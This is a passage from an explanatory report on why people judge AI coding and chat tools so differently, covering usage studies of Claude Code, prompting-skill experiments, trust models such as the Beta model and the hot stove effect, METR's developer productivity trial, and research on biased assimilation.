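Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, which may favor experienced users if they state the goal clearly and confirm that the answer worked, because their transcripts are then easier to score as successes. Anthropic also compared different people rather than following the same people over time, and could not observe anyone who had stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and half 60%, because of differences in their work that the adjustments miss. If everyone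 in the second half quits within six months, the remaining veterans will succeed 70% of the time and newcomers 65%, a 5-point gap even though nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship problem, which is especially serious here because the people who quit probably include many of those with the lowest opinions of Claude.

Even taken at face value, a 4-point difference means four more successes in a hundred conversations, while the two users with opposite task mixes saw success rates 52 points apart. Some people surely improve with practice by much more than the average, but the average effect is far too small to change a user's verdict from "a waste of time" to "reliable".

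### Expertise in coding sessions

Differences in domain expertise seem to matter more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse. By this standard, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce is an expert.

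Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as a passed test, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as troubled if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts. A troubled session counted as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code.

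| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

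Many successful sessions leave no hard evidence in the transcript, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that experts fail two times in three. The rates are more useful for comparing skill levels. Verified success roughly doubles between novice and intermediate, then rises by at most five points between intermediate and expert. In troubled sessions, the rate of at least partial success hardly changes after the intermediate level. Expertise can therefore help explain why a novice and a competent user disagree about Claude Code, but not much of a disagreement between two experts.

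The one exception is that an expert who tests the agent on an unfamiliar kind of work may get a novice's results and report them with an expert's authority. The senior engineer with the Rust question would be in this position.

A background in programming made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

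Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, subject, estimated value and month, from people in the same broad occupational group, which addresses the worry that experts choose easier tasks. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the user may look confused, and so less expert. This could explain some of the gap between novices and others, and only a separate measure of expertise, taken before the session, would show how much.

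### Experiments on prompting skill

Research from outside the AI companies supports the idea that using AI well is a separate skill. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34. It was 0.64 in a group that answered more questions alone, which allowed a more precise measure of their ability without AI. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI was unrelated to their ability without it.

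People whose prompts showed a better grasp of what information the model had and lacked performed better when they used AI, but not when they worked without it. Riedl and Weidmann treat this result cautiously because language models scored the prompts, and because a well-specified prompt might get a better answer whether or not its writer considered what information the model had.

Long professional experience doesn't seem to bring this skill. *Prompt Coach* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tutor for software developers, found a correlation of just 0.11 between developers' years of experience and the quality of their prompts, so experience accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality. An AI model also graded these prompts.

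Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 students to study how language models work, either with the free version of ChatGPT or with any resources except language models. ChatGPT improved exam results on average. The gains depended on the students' competence at prompting the system and checking its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. The least competent gained little or did worse. However, the students rated their own competence, and only access to ChatGPT was randomized, so competent students may have differed from the others in ways that would have helped them anyway.

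The best evidence would come from teaching people to prompt and seeing whether their results improve. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, did this with 55 engineering students. One group had a 45-minute lesson on prompting, and the other had a lesson of the same length on reading code. Scores on an eight-problem test rose by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group, which is less than one extra problem solved, and by 1.1 points in the code-reading group. The difference was not statistically significant. Confidence in prompting rose much more, by 35.4 points in the prompting group and 21.9 in the code-reading group, and that difference was significant. The code-reading group's result is more worrying, because its members became far more confident while hardly improving.

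Telling people how to use AI can also backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, everyone had the same Microsoft Copilot assistant. Pairs who had to discuss a plan by video and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript produced worse documents than pairs who worked however they liked. Among pairs given this procedure, 77 people couldn't connect with their partner, and only 37 used Copilot jointly as intended. Separate training that presented AI as a "thought partner" was associated with higher quality among the best individual documents. But the control group worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the time of day may have contributed to both results.

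Some tasks need little skill with AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant helped everyone, but it helped people with less education considerably more.

Together, these studies make it likely that some people get much more than others out of the same system. They are much weaker evidence that a short course would change a sceptic's mind.

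### "You're using it wrong"

Enthusiasts often blame the user for disappointing results, and sometimes they are right. A novice who gives up at the first error might well have succeeded with a clearer request, and the abandonment figures suggest that this is fairly common.

Someone can check the claim by giving the same task to a different operator. The operator should use the same version, files and tools, and shouldn't know the answer in advance, because people can easily put hints into a prompt without noticing. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success and how much time and how many attempts are allowed. If the operator succeeds, the first user's skill was probably the problem. If several good operators fail, the complaint stands for that task. To test the version instead, someone can run the disappointed user's original prompts on the newer model, as Jahani and colleagues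 did with images.

None of the large usage studies did this. Anthropic compared similar sessions, not identical tasks. The later scans of curl came closer, since AISLE found vulnerabilities in code where other companies' tools had found none. But AISLE used a different system as well as different operators.

The claim that a user lacks skill becomes unfalsifiable when the only evidence for it is that the system failed. No result could then count against the system, because its defenders blame the user for every failure. The same happens when they answer each failure by recommending a newer version, more context or another attempt, without saying how much would be enough. Even an agent that fails 90% of the time will eventually succeed if it has unlimited attempts and someone to pick out the good one.

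Blaming bad results on the user's lack of skill is also sometimes plainly wrong. In October 2025 Karpathy said that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his small project for building a chatbot from scratch. Few people could have been better qualified to use them. He said that nanochat's code was unusual and the agents kept mistaking it for the more typical code they had seen in training. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The user was the same, so a newer version explains the change much better than a sudden gain in skill, although the two remarks don't concern exactly the same work.

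An unskilled user's verdict may still be accurate about what similar users will get. A hospital buying a tool for staff with no time to train needs to know how it performs for those staff, and an expert's results would be a poor guide to that.

### Who deserves the credit

Critics make the opposite accusation, that skilled users do the hard part themselves and then credit the system. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude produced these counts, which treat all decisions equally even though one planning decision can matter more than fifty choices about code. Each prompt from an expert also led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. That could mean that experts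 delegate more, or that they explain the job so well that the agent has less to work out.

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o working alone answered 71% of the questions correctly, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%. The 32-point gap shrank to about six points when people worked with the models. Someone who saw only the joint results would think the two models almost equally good and would greatly overestimate what Llama could do unattended.

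The people don't deserve all the credit either. Alone, they answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Llama raised their performance by an estimated 16 points and GPT-4o by 24. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong, the pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always deferring to whichever partner was more likely to be right. Some of the improvement seems to have come from the exchange itself, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between person and model.

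Measuring what the system contributes requires testing the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Few users do the first two. Lütke's result is real, but it depended on an agent that could run 120 experiments and a project with 974 tests to catch the agent's mistakes. An engineer who tries the same agent on untested code after hearing about it may well be disappointed, even if both of them report their results accurately.

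## How early successes and failures become lasting opinions

People who give up on an AI system stop learning about it. How much they use the system depends on how much they trust it, and most of the evidence that could change their trust comes from using it. One bad afternoon can therefore settle somebody's opinion for months, while a colleague who had better luck that afternoon keeps using the system and learning how good it is. The two can reach very different verdicts even if they are equally skilled and used the same version for the same tasks.

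### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust in a machine with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds a fixed weight to α, and a failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values represent what the person thought of the machine beforehand. (α and β are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its mean. Hence the name "Beta model".)

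The test of the model used data from 39 people who each worked through 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after every round. For most participants, a failure had more weight in the model than a success. The model's predictions of reported trust were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

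To see how this process can divide users, take a system that gets 80% of tasks right and a user who starts with α = β = 1, so that trust is 0.5. A success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 2 to β, and the user quits once trust falls below 0.5. (The quitting rule is an addition. Guo and Yang's participants reported their trust for all 100 rounds.)

| First tries | α | β | Trust | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
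| Failure | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 20% | Quits |
| Success, then failure | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 16% | Quits |
| Success, then success | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 64% | Carries on |

So 36% of users give up within two tries on a system that succeeds four times out of five. A few more quit later, and in the long run exactly half of all users do. The other half carry on, and their trust settles near

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.67

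Everyone in this example follows the same rule with the same system, so only luck separates the two groups. Even those who keep using the system trust it less than its 80% reliability would justify, because each failure counts double.

Luck matters most at the start. Someone whose first two tries succeed has only a 22% chance of ever quitting, as does someone who starts at α = 3 because colleagues have praised the system. A failure on the first try cuts trust from 0.50 to 0.25, but a failure after a hundred typical tries cuts it only from 0.66 to 0.65.

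### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that when people and organizations repeat whatever has worked, they become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

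The effect happens even when nobody overreacts to failure. If a success and a failure both have a weight of 1 in the worked example, the users who stay end up with a trust of 0.8, which is exactly right. But a quarter of users still quit with too low an opinion and never learn that it is too low. Counting failures double raises that share to a half.

The bias is toward underestimation. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underestimate it avoid it and don't find out they were wrong. Denrell extends the argument to people who merely use the option less. Few programmers abandon AI entirely, but one who restricts an agent to small jobs after a bad week will collect little evidence about how it handles large ones.

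The theory implies that a former user's low opinion has had less chance to be corrected than a current user's high one. It does not imply that sceptics are usually wrong, because many people quit a tool that really is bad at their work, and more experience would only confirm their opinion.

Patience reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that people who learn slowly also stay longer with options that really are poor. With the original weights, a user who completes ten tasks before judging the system has a 12% chance of ending up with trust below 0.5, whereas 36% of users give up after two tries. But if the system succeeds only 30% of the time, a user who waits that long will sit through about seven failures.

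### Comparing the system with oneself

Experts can usually do the work themselves, so they also have to decide whether the system is better than they are. Gao and Lee (2006) modeled this choice in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory treats a choice as a preference that builds up until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended it to people who choose repeatedly between automatic and manual control, where each choice affects what they see next.

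The process has four steps:

1. The operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is. If its performance is visible, the belief moves towards what the operator sees. Otherwise, it drifts back towards the operator's initial belief.
2. Trust follows the belief with a delay. Leaving out random variation, new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief. A small s means high inertia. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way.
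3. Preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. The operator switches to manual control when preference falls below −θ, and back to automation when it rises above +θ.

Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and θ at about 0.27. Suppose an operator on automatic control has a trust of 0.8 and a steady self-confidence of 0.6. The automation develops a fault, and the operator's belief in it drops to 0.2. Trust then falls to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, and the operator takes over at the third step. If a repair raises the belief to 0.9, the operator needs five steps to return to automatic control. If the repair raises it only to 0.85, preference can never rise above 0.25, which is below θ, so the operator stays on manual control even though the automation is clearly better.

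The same gap could keep a confident expert from returning to an AI tool that now outperforms them. It also means that two experts who trust a tool equally may behave differently because one has more confidence in their own work.

Gao and Lee checked the model against data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, with faults that affected either the automatic or the manual controls. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much the operators relied on automation. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit, so the result shows that the model can reproduce this behaviour but doesn't show that it could have predicted it.

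Gao and Lee also repeat a suggestion from Lee and See's review that a small difference in people's initial willingness to trust can have a large effect if it changes their first decision. Their simulations support this only in part. An initial bias towards manual control made little difference, because every trial began under automatic control and the operators could see how well it worked. A bias towards automation mattered much more, because operators could learn how good they were at manual control only by trying it. So an initial bias lasted when it kept operators from observing the alternative.

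In another simulation, the simulated operators returned to automation sooner after faults ended if they could observe its performance without relying on it. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch how a radar performs even when they don't act on its information, but people can find out whether a photocopier's sorting function works only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and not in others.

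With most AI assistants, a programmer who cancels a subscription sees little of what the next version can do. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, dismissed the excitement about Mythos Preview as marketing, but he kept receiving AI-written vulnerability reports and could see their quality improve whether or not he ran the tools himself.

### When errors come first

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures matters only because it can make people quit. Someone who stays to the end has the same totals, and so the same opinion, whatever the order. Experiments in which everybody stays can therefore show whether early errors also lower people's opinions in some other way.

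In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods to 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university entomology courses. Each picture came with a label and highlighted regions that supposedly explained it. Participants thought they were reviewing an AI classifier, but an entomologist had prepared the material so that 19 labels were right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first and others all the wrong ones. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

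The order of correct and incorrect labels made a large difference to the domain experts' trust and no significant difference to the novices'. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it, although every label in the second half of the session was correct. Of these 27 experts, only eight described a slight increase in trust, eleven said they had distrusted the system throughout, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

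Both groups of experts had seen the same 40 labels by the end, so the Beta model would predict the same final trust for both. Yet the experts who saw the errors first estimated the system's overall accuracy to be lower. Early errors must have changed how they weighed or remembered the later evidence. The effect on trust itself is less certain. On a longer questionnaire at the end, the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

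A system that is always wrong in one half of an experiment and always right in the other is also unlike most real systems. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, used a milder contrast and found almost no effect of order. In their first experiment, 359 people checked whether a fictitious image classifier had drawn a box around the face in a blurred photograph, and moved the box if it hadn't. The classifier was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

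The three groups' average ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7. The order in which people saw errors had one small effect on their behaviour. When the classifier was wrong on a difficult photograph, people who had seen more errors early agreed with it slightly less (0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 1).

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results diverge. Participants in the second could correct the system and had no professional knowledge at stake. The order of successes and failures was also much more extreme in the first, so expertise alone may not explain the difference.

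### Failures that nobody notices

The novices in Nourani and colleagues' study trusted the classifier whether they saw its successes or its failures first, and they overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell which labels were wrong. A failure lowers trust only if the user recognizes it. In the worked example with double weight on failures, a user who mistakes half of the failures for successes sees the system succeed 90% of the time. The chance of ever quitting falls from 50% to 22%, and the trust of those who stay settles at 0.82 instead of 0.67. Domain experts may therefore end up with a lower opinion of a system than novices simply because they catch more of its mistakes.

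Research on language models fits this account. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning, some of which contained errors. Those who spotted an error reported much lower trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning. However, sceptical people may look harder for errors, so spotting one may not be what lowered their trust.

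*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

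Four failures in a row reduced reliance but didn't end it, partly because the student had little confidence on the fifth question. When students got no feedback, the assistant's record didn't help them at all. Jones and colleagues found that, with feedback, people followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

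Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw errors, which suggests that many users don't begin at the neutral 0.5 of the worked example. The students weren't experts, and experts can use their own knowledge in place of feedback, but only within their field. Even then, mistakes in some fields take a long time to show. A business strategist may wait a year to learn whether the advice was good.

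Even failures that people notice don't always ruin their trust. In a 2025 survey of people who use language models, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% said that encountering hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) had not changed their trust. Another 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Many said their trust depended on how much was at stake. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether people's behaviour changed.

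*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) describes a more limited reaction. One postgraduate began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. He stopped trusting it for complex work but still used it for tasks such as correcting grammar. In the paper's survey of 115 students, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than the rest did (3.43 out of 5, against 2.85). Stack Overflow's survey of programmers found the same pattern, and in both surveys it is unclear whether the trust or the frequent use came first.

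### Do people follow different rules?

Two people may also respond differently to the same run of successes and failures. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the Beta model predicts, "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported low trust almost throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same groups among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. The disbelievers had reported lower expectations of automation in a questionnaire beforehand, and the oscillators were more frustrated than the Bayesians.

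In a larger 2024 experiment, 91 of the 130 participants were in the Bayesian group, 14 were oscillators and 25 were disbelievers. If experts are similar, most of them revise their opinions as they see evidence, while perhaps one in five starts with a low opinion and keeps it.

There are reasons not to take the three types too literally. K-means clustering, the sorting method, divides people into as many groups as the researcher specifies, even when they vary smoothly. Guo and Yang chose three groups, as did Bhat and colleagues, because adding more improved the fit less. Both teams also sorted people partly by how badly the Beta model predicted their trust, so an "oscillator" is partly someone the model doesn't fit. All of these results come from about an hour with a simulated drone, so they are weak evidence of whether a disbeliever in drones would also be a disbeliever in coding agents.

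### Systems that keep improving

AI companies replace their models every few months, but Guo and Yang assumed a machine whose ability never changes. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how changes in reliability affect trust. Over 300 trials, people had to identify the dominant colour in a display, with a recommendation from an automated system. Trust fell when the system's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a second experiment, where reliability started at 70%.

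Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation*, an account by one of the researchers, adds that trust kept dropping even after the system had become 100% reliable. With a steady rise in reliability and the weights from the worked example, the Beta model wrongly predicts that trust would dip early and then climb to about 0.60 by the last trial. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

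Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment gives a more hopeful result. Its 354 participants first worked with a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told them that the model was being updated, and after five seconds everyone continued with the same 60% classifier. A poor first session did not lower later trust. Average ratings in the three groups were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 out of 7, and agreement with the classifier was also nearly identical.

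Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would explain why trust recovered here and not in the colour task, where the system improved gradually. But they told everyone about the update, so they had no comparison group that didn't hear the announcement. Their first experiment had found little effect of order anyway.

The name and announcement of a new AI model therefore matter. A sceptic who hears about a new model may give it a fresh start, while one who sees only "ChatGPT" may carry over an opinion from two models ago. But an announcement helps only if the sceptic then tries the model. Participants in these experiments could not stay away for months and miss several releases, so the results may understate how long a bad impression lasts. Karpathy found coding agents unhelpful in October 2025 but kept trying them, and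 had changed his mind by February. Novices who abandon a coding session at the first sign of trouble may never see the version that would have worked for them.

Long experience can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a new version raises the system's reliability from 80% to 95%, and two people each give it twenty tasks and see nineteen succeed. A newcomer who starts at α = β = 1 reaches a trust of 0.87. A veteran of a hundred typical tasks on the old version rises only from 0.66 to 0.70, because the old version's failures still count. Veterans can avoid this by discounting what they learned from the old version, but only if they know it has been replaced.

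## Why users misjudge their own experience

A programmer who keeps using an AI agent avoids the hot stove effect, because they keep collecting evidence about the agent. They can see whether the code works, but not how long the job would have taken without AI, because they did it only once. Their opinion of how much the system helps therefore depends on a guess about that time, and in 2025 a group of experts were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

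### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

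Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On a task that takes an hour without AI, a developer would believe they had finished in 48 minutes when they had taken 71. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

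The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

The developers had also logged the times themselves, but one person's log would have been little help in judging AI's effect. If two-thirds of a developer's tasks take between half and twice the typical time, the developer would need about 130 tasks with AI and 130 without to clearly distinguish a 19% slowdown from ordinary variation. The average participant completed 15 in all. Outside a trial, people also don't assign tasks at random, so the ones they give to AI differ from the ones they keep.

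Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so any who noticed the slowdown could have stopped. Most kept using it, although they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 69% continued using Cursor after the study. Some said the work took less effort with AI. They may have mistaken ease for speed, or preferred the easier way. Practice made no clear difference over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. There was a speed-up beyond 50 hours, but too little data for a firm conclusion.

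The slowdown does not describe current tools, because the models in the trial are long out of date. After its follow-up in February 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have helped. People may still misjudge AI's effect on their work as badly as they did then, but the evidence is thin. METR knows of no other study that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same outcome.

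Users can also miss problems that their use of AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. Individual gains had persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A developer who feels faster may be right, even if a colleague has to spend longer checking the result. The data show trends rather than the results of an experiment, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

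### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of speed can mislead. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and it would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 36 hours go on as before. Averaged over the week, the speed-up is

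0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

But the researcher would never have built the website without AI. If the website is worth 8 hours of ordinary work, the week's output rises from 40 hours' worth to 44, or 1.1 times as much.

The survey is weak evidence about real gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Two questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

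METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR offers four possible reasons. Its staff know about the 2025 trial and may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or taken the trial too seriously and overcorrected. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but nobody measured the staff's actual gains, so the survey can't show which is right.

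Respondents also looked back to March 2025 and gave a median estimate of 1.3 times for their gain in value. The trial that measured a slowdown was midway through that month. It involved different people and different work, so both results could be right. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that another year of use had made people more doubtful about their early gains.

### Reading the same evidence differently

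Users also learn from published tests and other people's results, but their existing opinions bias how they judge this evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, two invented studies. One suggested that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Each side accepted evidence for its own view more easily, a tendency called "biased assimilation", and said that reading both studies had strengthened its opinion.

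The first of these findings has held up better than the second. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 adults online and got the same lopsided ratings. They also randomly assigned other participants different mixtures of evidence, and both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they saw. The original experiment had no such comparison and relied on students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

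People seem to judge unwelcome evidence more harshly because they examine it more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and searched them more thoroughly for faults. An AI enthusiast could easily find real faults in METR's trial, such as its 16 participants and old models, and a sceptic could do the same with METR's survey. Experts may be especially good at finding such faults, but this is a guess, because these experiments used students and members of the public, not expert AI users.

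People who read the same evidence differently are not always making a mistake. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that White is ahead. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she believes Smith is playing White, and the other concludes that Jones is stronger because he believes Jones is.

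The argument over curl could have worked in the same way. Suppose an AI model scans a program and returns a short list of flaws. This is a good sign if the code has few flaws to find, since a poor model would have padded the list with false alarms. It is a bad sign if the code has many. With invented numbers, the chance of a short list might be:

| | Code nearly clean | Code full of flaws |
|---|---|---|
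| Excellent model | 90% | 10% |
| Mediocre model | 30% | 60% |

An enthusiast thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is excellent and a 90% chance that the code is nearly clean. For this person, the chance of a short list is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the model is excellent and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 if it is mediocre. After seeing the short list, the enthusiast's confidence that the model is excellent should be

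(0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.33) = 0.85

A sceptic who starts at 30%, and gives the code only a 10% chance of being clean, should drop to 12%. The sceptic and the enthusiast began 40 points apart and are now 73 points apart, and neither has made an error. To bring them closer, somebody has to check the code. If it turns out to be full of flaws, the enthusiast should fall to 28% and the sceptic to 7%.

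This shows that divergence can be rational, not that it usually is. When Jern and colleagues filled in such models with random probabilities, between 5% and 12% of simulated cases produced divergence. They don't claim that the students in 1979 reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out. They reanalysed studies about subjects such as the death penalty, caffeine and nuclear power, so those studies don't show how often experts have good reasons for diverging over AI.

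This defence also has a limit. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that standard probability theory forbids *predictable* polarization, whatever people's background beliefs, though Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that even predictable polarization can be rational. On the standard view, if you know that the next piece of evidence will make you more sceptical, you should be more sceptical already. The enthusiast in the example passes this test, because a long list would have cut their confidence from 70% to 39%, but someone who can't name any result that would have moved them the other way fails it.

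### Professional identity and the "AI" label

Experts may have personal reasons to resist a system that does their job. Karpathy admitted that telling a model in words what code to write "hurts the ego a bit", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He predicted that AI would divide engineers who mainly enjoy writing code from those who mainly enjoy building things. Drawing on a 2026 working paper about professional identity, the Harvard research institute D3 advises managers to present AI as an evolution of their teams. But that advice concerns AI adoption, and an engineer who misses writing code could still judge an agent's work fairly.

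Experiments can test for unfairness by giving people identical work under different labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts wrote the advice that came with each X-ray, but half the participants thought it came from an AI system. Radiologists who thought so rated the advice about half a point lower. Whether the advice was right affected ratings roughly twice as much. The AI label made no significant difference among the other physicians, who knew less about X-rays.

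Radiologists thought less of advice labeled as AI, and this gap remained after Gaube and colleagues adjusted for personal differences, including how strongly each physician identified with the profession. This suggests that experts defending their territory may not explain the gap. The radiologists still followed the "AI" advice, and the label had no significant effect on anyone's diagnoses.

A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found the reverse, with physicians rating advice higher when it was labeled as coming from AI. All the advice in the later experiment was correct, while a quarter of the advice in the earlier one was wrong. This difference doesn't obviously explain the reversal, because the label had much the same effect on right and wrong advice in the earlier experiment.

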